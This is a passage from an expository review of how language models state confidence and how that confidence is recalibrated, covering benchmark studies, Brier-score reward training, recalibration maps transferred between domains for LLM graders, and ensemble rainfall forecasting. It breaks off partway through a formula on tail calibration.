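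Writing out the reasoning first also disturbs calibration, even in base models. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so the base models were underconfident. The probability of the final answer token is also a poor measure of confidence, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost certain to answer C, however poor the reasoning was.

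Poorly calibrated token probabilities may still rank answers usefully. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions requiring facts from several paragraphs, then measured both its token probabilities and its stated confidence. The average token probability of the answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72 for separating right from wrong answers. The stated confidence had a similar ECE, 0.37, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A recalibration map could therefore have improved the token probabilities considerably, but the best it could do with the stated confidence was to replace every value with the average accuracy.

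### Why stated numbers bunch near the top

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, in whole numbers, after each answer to questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 permitted values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Across the six models, accuracy at the model's most common value was 10 to 29 percentage points below that value.

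Models still favor certain numbers when the scale changes. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 60 and 100, the models' reports clustered even more tightly near the top of the scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, which has few round numbers, at least 58% of each model's reports were still multiples of five, and up to 21% fell well outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang attribute the pattern to how often such numbers occur in the training text, so a stated 95 may partly reflect how common that number is in the text. Their experiments did not test the training text itself. In every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than a scale from 0 to 100.

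The way a model is asked also affects the confidence it states. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of asking, including a number from 0 to 100 and five labels from "certain" to "no idea". All the correlations between formats were well below 0.60, and one was slightly negative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when models were asked about each of four mutually exclusive options, their confidences added up to more than 100%. The total averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the user had supplied the answer, and 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own.

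The confidence that small models state can carry almost no information about whether their answers are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does.

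Most recalibration maps also cannot correct a stated 100%. Its log-odds are infinite, so temperature scaling returns 100% at any temperature, and Platt scaling and beta calibration do the same when their slopes are positive. Clipping the input first allows a correction, but the result depends on the clipping value. To bring Gemini's 100s down to their observed 79%, the temperature must be 5.2 if 100% is entered as 99.9%, and 3.5 if it is entered as 99%. The higher temperature turns a stated 95% into 64%, and the lower one turns it into 70%. Isotonic regression avoids the problem because it can assign 79% to every stated 100%, but it has little information to fit from when three values cover most of the data.

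### Eleven models on six question sets

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of stated confidence. This preregistered study tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models. It calculates ECE using ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%, so that those answers are not averaged with ones given at 92% or 95%.

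Of the six question sets, BoolQ tests general knowledge, SciQ tests scientific knowledge, SAT-EN tests reading, and LSAT-AR contains logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. In HaluEval, the model states the probability that a supplied answer is correct, and about half of the supplied answers are fabricated. In LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues devised, the model predicts lifespans.

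Overall, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap is an average over both overconfidence and underconfidence, as three of the models show.

| Question set | GPT-4o: stated / right | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stated / right | GPT-o3: stated / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 93% / 85% | 99% / 85% | 83% / 86% |
| HaluEval | 76% / 52% | 60% / 52% | 54% / 52% |
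| LSAT-AR | 86% / 36% | 98% / 97% | 82% / 97% |
| SAT-EN | 79% / 93% | 93% / 99% | 76% / 98% |
| SciQ | 92% / 97% | 95% / 98% | 83% / 98% |
| LifeEval | 60% / 55% | 53% / 54% | 54% / 54% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean stated confidence on BoolQ was 99.35%, but it got 15.1% of the questions wrong. With a mean that high, at most 6.5% of its answers can have had a confidence below 90%. Even if all of those were wrong, at least 9% of the answers at 90% or above were wrong too, while their stated confidence implied an error rate under 0.65%. DeepSeek-R1 had a similarly high average on the logic puzzles, 99.7%, with a lower error rate. It missed four of 86, which was still far more than the roughly one quarter of a miss that its confidence implied.

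Stated confidence in the nineties was too low on easier material. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 93% confidence on the reading questions and answered 99% of them correctly. GPT-o3 stated much lower confidence and was underconfident on all four sets of ordinary exam and quiz questions. Lowering every stated confidence above 90% would improve calibration on BoolQ but worsen it on SAT-EN.

Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that all eleven models answered in a usable format, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also excluded 54 answers such as "maybe", so the results do not cover cases where a model hedged instead of choosing. The HaluEval prompt presents each supplied answer as the model's own earlier answer. Models have been found to state higher confidence in their own answers, so this framing may have raised the confidence figures.

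Michael and colleagues could also compare stated confidence with token probabilities for three models. Their ECE was similar, though usually slightly better for stated confidence. The token probabilities were usually higher than the stated confidence, and fewer than 1% of them were multiples of 5%, whereas the stated numbers often were. The comparison gives stated confidence an advantage because the models had reasoned in writing before they answered.

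### The hard-easy effect

LifeEval varies the difficulty of a task and keeps everything else the same. A typical item gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age of death, then states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables supply the exact probability for any guess, so the test needs no observed deaths and has no sampling noise in the outcome.

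At a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points as the true probability rose by 82, or about 0.56 points for each point of true probability. A straight line through the two results crosses perfect calibration at about 66%, with overconfidence below that point and underconfidence above it.

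Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Noise alone can produce the effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of all questions and a 60% chance on the other half. On each question, it states the correct one of these two numbers 80% of the time and the other number 20% of the time. Its mean confidence on the easy questions is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, which is too low, and on the hard ones it is 66%, which is too high. Over all questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

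The same noise makes answers at the top of the scale overconfident. Of the answers stated at 90%, a fifth come from hard questions, so only 84% are right. A model can therefore be too cautious on easy questions and too confident in its highest statements, even with no bias on average. But this noise cannot explain an average gap of nine points, which Michael and colleagues attribute partly to the choice of difficult questions and partly to gaps in a model's knowledge that it cannot detect.

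Models differ greatly in how much their confidence responds to difficulty. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, so a coefficient of 1 means that confidence does not respond at all and 0 means that it fully adjusts. The average was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, stated about 80% confidence on average, almost regardless of the margin. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained specific values from the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.18 with almost no sign of such recall, and the hard-easy effect remained after they removed all suspect answers.

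The effect limits what a recalibration map can do, because the map uses only the stated confidence and not the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o stated 86% on the logic puzzles, where it was right 36% of the time, and 79% on the reading questions, where it was right 93% of the time. If every answer is treated as having the average confidence for its task, a constant log-odds shift fitted on the puzzles is −2.35. Applying that shift to the reading questions lowers the 79% to 27%, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 14 points to 66. A map fitted on hard questions can therefore make a model much too underconfident on easy ones. Fitting the map on easy questions instead would raise the confidence of wrong answers to hard ones.

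### Scoring probabilities one by one

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, scored each stated probability of 15 models with the Brier score. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and ran each model on them three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

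Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was almost always near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it bore little relation to accuracy. Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Newer models did not always do better, since Flash-Lite scored worse than both Gemini 2.5 models in the test.

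Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time (0.25 × 0.75). This baseline is harder to beat than it looks. A model that is right with frequency a and always states a scores a(1 − a), which is highest, and therefore worst, when a is one half, so the random guesser scores better than a model that is right half the time and always states 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the baseline, but it was right on 67% of questions and would have scored 0.220 by stating 67% every time, so its confidence did carry information. Flash-Lite was right on 55% and would have scored 0.247 by always stating 55%, but it scored 0.367, so its stated confidence was much worse than a constant.

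On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They usually stated 25% confidence, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the models guessed right more than 25% of the time. Perhaps the answer options were not equally plausible. Chance could also explain the result, because with only 50 such questions a pure guesser would often score anywhere between about 13% and 37%, and repeated runs on the same questions do little to narrow that range. For most uses, this underconfidence is much less harmful than a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence.

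All these tests compare a probability with an outcome that either happened or did not. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, instead built three simulated settings in which the true probability of each case is known exactly. The model reads a short memo about a paper under review, a company in debt or an AI system suspected of leaking a secret, and states how likely acceptance, default or a leak is. Hidden factors, whose distribution the designers chose, settle the outcome. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log loss of the stated probability minus that of the true one:

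KL = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

where p is the true probability and q the stated one. If the true chance of acceptance is 86%, stating 95% costs 0.06, stating 99% costs 0.25, and stating 99.9% costs 0.56.

Among 16 models that each saw 25 solved examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the lowest on the other two tasks. More examples did not always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence on peer review rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Stating about 99.7% for a case with a true probability of 86% would give a divergence of 0.411. Dai and colleagues found the opposite for Jev, a model built to output decisions and probabilities, whose divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203. Luna's results varied widely between tasks and repetitions, so the size of its increase is uncertain.

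### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence or whether it reasoned soundly or guessed. The model that Damani and colleagues trained this way answered 63% of questions correctly on the kind of question it was trained on, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that was wrong 37% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores.

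Their alternative subtracts a Brier score from the reward. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence q, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Log loss would not work here, because the best expected reward would be p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. In that range, the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

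Like the Brier score, this reward is insensitive near 0 and 1. Training with it strongly discourages a model from claiming 100% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, but gives it little incentive to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 0.1% error rate.

Large errors did shrink when Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained with an algebraically identical reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and average log loss from 4.99 to 0.50, while accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

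It is less clear how well such training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues trained on one kind of question and tested on several others. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics and eight general-reasoning benchmarks (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). The table gives average ECE.

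| Study and training data | Training | ECE on the same kind of task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, multi-paragraph questions | None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| | Correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| | Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | None | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| | Correctness reward | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| | Brier reward | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
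| | Correctness reward | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| | Brier reward | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| | Fine-tuning, then Brier reward | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In all three experiments, the correctness reward made calibration worse on tasks the model was not trained on, while the Brier reward made it better than before training. But even with the Brier reward, calibration error was at least twice as large on these tasks as on the training tasks, and seven times as large for the multi-paragraph questions. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar tasks the model still gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

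Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the clustering of stated confidences. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 50% before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces, so a value stated with probability π gets a push proportional to π. A value that appears once in a thousand answers gets at most a thousandth of the full push, even if it is the right one. In their run with the Brier reward, ECE fell but discrimination did not improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few frequently used numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

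Their remedy is to broaden the range of stated confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers for each target, so that low values are as common as high ones, and train it on the reasoning only when the answer was right. Fine-tuning first lowered ECE for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, on both groups of benchmarks. On general reasoning, fine-tuning alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding the Brier reward raised AUROC to 0.71.

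## Recalibrating a language model on one task and using it on another

Training a model to state calibrated confidence requires access to its weights and a lot of computation. A recalibration map requires only some answers marked right or wrong, and if a map fitted on one task also worked on others, developers wouldn't need to label new answers for each task. Afrin and Shihab tested whether maps transfer in this way on judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Developers can use these grades to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person, so the probabilities need to be accurate as well as the ranking.

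### Graders in eight domains

Eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were given a question, a reference answer and an answer from a small language model, and each wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the small model's answer was. The questions came from eight domains, including school mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and summaries of chats, with 40 items in each.

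Afrin and Shihab split each domain into 24 items and 16 items. They fitted maps on the 24 items of the source domain and tested them on the 24 items of a different target domain. The target's other 16 items served as a small sample for methods that use target data. There were 448 transfers, from eight graders, eight sources and seven targets for each source.

The table compares each method with the uncorrected scores. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

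| Method | Data used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Harm rate | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 source labels | −0.147 | 0.13 | −3.87 |
| Platt scaling | 24 source labels | −0.052 | 0.34 | −2.56 |
| Beta calibration | 24 source labels | −0.046 | 0.34 | −2.18 |
| Isotonic regression | 24 source labels | −0.078 | 0.33 | −3.11 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 source labels, 16 unlabelled target items | −0.052 | 0.34 | −2.60 |
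| Platt scaling with base-rate correction | 24 source labels, 16 unlabelled target items | +0.023 | 0.49 | −0.90 |
| Pooled temperature scaling | 168 labels from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 | −3.92 |
| Target temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 | −3.90 |
| Target Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 | −2.32 |

These gains look large because the uncorrected scores were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while assigning 50% to every answer would have scored 0.25. Source temperature scaling lowered the average to 0.267, the pooled version to 0.251 and the target version to 0.243, so even the best correction was only slightly better than a constant 50%. The graders also ranked answers badly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, so no recalibration map could have achieved much more.

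The estimates are uncertain because the same eight graders and eight domains recur in all the transfers. The 95% interval for source Platt scaling runs from −0.149 to +0.005. But temperature scaling kept its advantage when Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the items, and again when a different small model wrote the answers. In that replication, the harm rate was 0.08 for source temperature scaling and 0.24 for source Platt scaling.

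### Why one parameter carried over better than two

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) concludes that restricting the recalibration map to one parameter is typically unnecessary, because temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept. That is right for the fitting data, where the extra parameter can only improve the fit. But the intercept can worsen calibration on another task, because it reflects how often the answers were right in the source domain.

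Suppose a grader's scores carry no information and 3 of the 24 source answers are right. Platt scaling then fits a slope of zero and gives every answer 12.5%. In a target domain where 75% of the answers are right, that produces a Brier score of 0.58. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't produce the 12.5%. The best it can do with useless scores is flatten them all towards 50%, for a Brier score of about 0.25 in any domain. If the target were as hard as the source, Platt scaling would do much better than temperature scaling, with a score of 0.11. Using the fitted intercept in a new domain therefore assumes that accuracy there is similar to accuracy in the source domain.

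About a fifth of the source fits were close to this example, with a Platt slope below 0.01. Afrin and Shihab attribute these near-zero slopes to source domains in which nearly all or nearly none of the 24 answers were right. Beta calibration and isotonic regression also adapt to the source's accuracy, and their harm rates were about the same as Platt scaling's.

The maps fitted on the target help separate the effect of the shift from the effect of small samples. Fitting on the target instead of another domain improved the Brier score by a further 0.084 for Platt scaling but only 0.024 for temperature scaling, even though the target maps had fewer labels. Moving between domains therefore hurt Platt scaling more than three times as much. When both methods used target labels, Platt scaling's score was still 0.035 worse than temperature scaling's, probably because 16 cases are too few to estimate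 two parameters well.

Temperature scaling produced a larger average gain when fitted on pooled labels from seven domains than when fitted on one domain. The harm rate was slightly higher with pooling, at 0.17 compared with 0.13, but the intervals around both figures are far wider than that difference.

A recalibration map can transfer poorly even between similar tasks. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. Platt scaling and isotonic regression substantially reduced calibration error on the set used for fitting, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 examples. The fitted maps often transferred well from one set or model to another but poorly in the reverse direction.

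### Importance weights and base rates

Two of the methods in the table try to adapt a source map using target items without labels. Importance weighting is the standard remedy for covariate shift. If L(x) is the expected loss on input x, which covariate shift leaves unchanged, then

Σₓ P_target(x) · L(x) = Σₓ P_source(x) · w(x) · L(x), with w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

Minimising the weighted loss on source cases is therefore the same as minimising the loss on the target, provided the source contains every kind of input that occurs in the target. The weights are unknown in practice, so Afrin and Shihab estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish source questions from target questions by their words and word pairs. If the classifier gives a source question probability c of coming from the target, that question gets a weight proportional to c / (1 − c).

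The classifier separated the source and target questions almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Hardly any source question resembled a target question, so the source questions all had similarly low values of c. Once rescaled to an average of one, their weights were nearly equal. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², was 23.9; it would be 24 with equal weights and 1 if a single question had all the weight. The weighted fit was therefore almost identical to the ordinary one.

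A programming error could have produced the same result, so Afrin and Shihab also built an artificial shift in which the source and target overlapped and weighting had to matter. In that test, weighting cut the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. A comparison based on meaning rather than words might find more overlap between real domains, but they did not test one.

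The base-rate correction used the method of Saerens and colleagues, which estimates the target's base rate from unlabelled scores. Adding it to source Platt scaling turned an average improvement of 0.052 into an average deterioration of 0.023, and with the second set of answers it made 59% of the transfers worse than no correction. The same procedure helped in an artificial test with pure label shift.

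Switching from arithmetic to programming is unlikely to be a pure label shift. If a grader gives lower scores to all programs, right or wrong, the estimated share of right answers also falls, and the label-shift correction then lowers the scores further.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Better weights or a better estimate of the base rate might help in particular cases, but Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that no method can guarantee calibration in the target from unlabelled target data alone.

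1. Imagine a target in which every case has the same input and the same score.
2. In world A, 25% of these cases are true. In world B, 75% are.
3. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both worlds, so any procedure must output the same probability q in both.
4. The calibration error is |q − 0.25| in world A and |q − 0.75| in world B. These two errors add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25.

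The same reasoning applies to any pair of rates, and the guaranteed error is half the difference between them. Near the ends of the scale, even a small absolute difference can matter. If the true rate could be either 99.9% or 98%, the safest compromise is 98.95%. If the true rate is 99.9%, that compromise overstates the chance of error about tenfold.

Ruling out one of the worlds requires either labels from the target or an assumption about how the target resembles the source. Similar accuracy in both domains doesn't ensure that a map will transfer well, because two domains can have the same accuracy and very different relations between score and outcome. In the experiment, the gap in accuracy was only weakly related to how much source Platt scaling helped or hurt. The correlation was 0.25 for the first set of answers and 0.09 for the second, and both intervals included zero.

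### What sixteen labels can do

Target labels can be used to check a source map or to fit a new one. Afrin and Shihab check a map using the fact that calibration error is at least the difference between the target's accuracy and the average corrected score. If 40% of the answers are right and the corrected scores average 70%, the error is at least 30 points. The test is very weak once it allows for sampling noise. With 16 labels it never rejected a map, and in simulations with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 10 points. Fitting a temperature on the same 16 labels gave the best Brier score and the lowest harm rate in the table.

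Sixteen labels can correct gross overconfidence, but they contain almost no information about rates near 0 or 1. Sixteen right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 17%. If 5% of the answers in a domain are right, a sample of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no right answers, and Platt scaling can then push every score close to zero.

That may explain an odd result in the table. Platt scaling had a much better Brier score when fitted on the target than when fitted on another domain, but its log loss improved slightly less (2.32 against 2.56). A few near-certain misses could account for the smaller improvement, though the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the difference between them.

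Afrin and Shihab report no separate results for extreme probabilities, so log loss is the only evidence on them. They clipped the scores one in a million short of 0 and 1, which keeps the loss on every error finite. Source temperature scaling lowered the average log loss by 3.87, so the uncorrected average must have been higher than 3.87. A grader that was 97% confident and wrong on every item would average only 3.5. Many of the errors must therefore have had scores very close to 0 or 1, and flattening the scores greatly reduced the loss from them. With only 24 test items per transfer, the results can't show whether the scores still near 0 or 1 after correction were right.

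### Stronger graders and actual decisions

Platt scaling fitted on another domain did worse with better graders. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299, and this scaling raised it by 0.018 and did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the scaling raised its score by 0.052. When Afrin and Shihab instead fitted Platt scaling on 16 labels from the target domain, it lowered the score by 0.118 for the four newer models and by 0.052 for Sonnet, with no harm in any of Sonnet's 56 transfers. A plausible reason is that better graders have less error to remove, while the intercept still carries over the source domain's accuracy. The test included only one frontier model, so the trend is only suggestive.

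A lower Brier score did not lead to better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab considered a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains for a fixed penalty. Temperature scaling cannot change any of these decisions, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Platt scaling can, and a version fitted on the seven other domains pushed so many scores below the threshold that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

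It is uncertain how far these results extend to current systems. Every grader except Sonnet had at most about 9 billion parameters, and the models that wrote the answers had 1 to 1.5 billion. One grader failed to produce a usable number on 21% of the items. These were counted as 0.5, but leaving such items out barely changed the results. In two domains, the labels came partly from text overlap and partly from another small model.

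### Using the labels already in the prompt

Users who ask a language model to classify text often put a few labelled examples in the prompt. Those examples come from the target task, so they can also serve as calibration data. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, compare the model's probabilities for each example with its label and feed the results to a small network, which outputs a corrected confidence for the new text. They trained this network on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks.

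On Phi-4-mini, a small open model, the network cut ECE from 25.7% to 7.2% when the examples were random and from 18.3% to 6.1% when they resembled the new case. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on only four of the tasks, ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5% with random examples and from 10.2% to 4.0% with similar ones.

Most of the gain comes from having any target labels. Fitting an ordinary temperature to the prompt's own examples reduced Phi-4-mini's ECE from 25.7% to 9.1%, about nine-tenths of the improvement. More flexible maps again did worse with so few examples. Averaged over three open models, isotonic regression left an ECE of 11.1%, compared with 5.4% for the network. The network can also slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On one set of product reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 4.3% to 6.3%. The method works only for classification and needs the model's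 token probabilities, or many repeated samples to estimate them.

### Changing the model instead of the map

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, try to correct the model's confidence without data from the target by retraining it with two linked objectives. The inner objective is ordinary log loss, computed after scaling and shifting each token's score by adjustable amounts. The outer objective adjusts those amounts to spread the predicted probabilities more evenly on held-out inputs, which discourages overconfidence without using labels.

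They trained four models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. The table gives the ECE and, for comparison, the ECE with a temperature fitted on similar multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Retraining on Alpaca | Temperature from multiple-choice questions |
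|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling worked well for the graders, but the temperature fitted on Alpaca did not, on average, improve the four models' calibration on the multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1, the best temperature was 0.53 on Alpaca and 2.18 on the multiple-choice questions. With two options, a temperature of 0.53 raises a confidence of 90% to 98%, while 2.18 lowers it to 73%. A single temperature can help on both tasks only if the model is overconfident on both or underconfident on both. The graders did the same job in every domain and were probably overconfident in most of them, whereas Alpaca and the multiple-choice test differ in format as well as subject.

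Retraining was better than no correction for all four models, but a temperature fitted on the right kind of question was better still. Retraining also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. When Jin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, so the 0.082 in the table came from a better-than-average run. They also chose each model's learning rates by lowest ECE, and the values they list for that choice match the final results, so the reported results may make the method look better than it is.

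A second test kept the answer format and changed only the questions, from one set of short factual questions (PopQA) to another (TriviaQA). Retraining reduced the average ECE of the four models from 0.085 to 0.067.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer the same question twice. They record whether the two answers agree and use isotonic regression to map a confidence score to the rate of agreement. Nobody has to mark the answers, and once the map is ready, the model needs to answer each new question only once. They tried the method with the average token probability and with a score learned from the model's internal state.

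When the calibration questions came from a different language or dataset than the test questions, average ECE was 0.175 for uncorrected token probabilities, 0.134 for recalibrated ones and 0.110 for the learned score. In mathematics, however, recalibrating token probabilities with a map fitted on another mathematics dataset raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140, whereas recalibrating on the same dataset had cut it from 0.102 to 0.045. The learned score, at 0.095, did slightly better than no correction when the mathematics datasets differed.

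The method can use unlabelled questions from the target task directly when they are available, but the two-world argument still applies, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question agrees with itself perfectly whether that answer is right or wrong. Zollo and colleagues therefore prove calibration only with respect to agreement, and only when the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution.

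Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a better guide to correctness on some tasks than on others. When models answered each test question 100 times and the share of matching answers was used as the confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.035 in mathematics but 0.141 on factual questions. The error was probably higher on factual questions because the models often repeated the same wrong fact.

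## Forecasts of heavy rain in Europe

A recalibration map for a language model is often fitted to only a few dozen labels. Weather services have far more data. They forecast for hundreds of places every day and learn the outcome of a one-day forecast the next day, so they can calibrate forecasts of common events, such as a wet day, very well. Heavy rain is harder because even long archives contain few cases of it. In this tail of the rainfall distribution, a correction can fail badly without the usual checks detecting it.

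### From simulations to probabilities

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physical models of the global atmosphere. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow as a simulation runs forward, so the centre runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions. The share of runs in this ensemble with more than 5 mm of rain at a given place is a first estimate of the probability of that much rain there. If 10 of the 51 runs exceed 5 mm, the estimate is about 20%. If none does, the estimate is zero, which is too low whenever such rain is possible.

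Raw ensembles also have systematic errors. They may be too wet or too dry, and the runs often resemble one another too closely, so the real weather falls outside their range too often. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a widely used correction. It replaces the 51 values with a smooth distribution from a chosen family, whose location and scale depend on the ensemble's mean m and standard deviation s:

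location = a + b·m, scale = c + d·s.

For rain, the probability below zero counts as the chance of a dry day. The coefficients a and b correct the amount of rain, and c and d correct the spread. This is similar to how a slope and an intercept correct a single probability in Platt scaling. The chosen distribution family determines how fast the probability falls for very large amounts.

Meteorologists often choose the coefficients that minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability of at most z millimetres, and y the amount that fell. Then

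CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each amount z, the squared term is the Brier score of the forecast that rain will not exceed z, and the integral adds up these scores over all amounts. The CRPS is a proper score, but it shares the Brier score's insensitivity to small probabilities.

Coefficients fitted to one version of a weather model may not suit the next. ECMWF typically updates its main forecast model once or twice a year (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). A forecasting service can continually refit the coefficients on a moving window of recent forecasts so that they adapt to upgrades and seasons, but the window holds very few extremes. If 0.5% of days bring more than 15 mm of rain, only about one in five 40-day windows at a station contains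 such a day.

Reforecasts provide more data. The centre runs the current model on past dates, whose weather is already known, and fits the correction to the results. Two reforecasts a week over 20 years give about 2,000 for each station, all from one version of the model. Only about ten of those would be for days with more than 15 mm, so the assumed distribution family still strongly influences the forecast above that amount.

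### How often and how much

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split the reliability of a forecast for heavy rain into two parts. For a high threshold t and a further amount x,

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) · P(Y > t + x | Y > t).

The first factor is the chance that rain exceeds the threshold, and the second describes by how much it does so. The occurrence ratio checks the first factor:

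occurrence ratio = (number of cases with y > t) / Σ (1 − F(t)),

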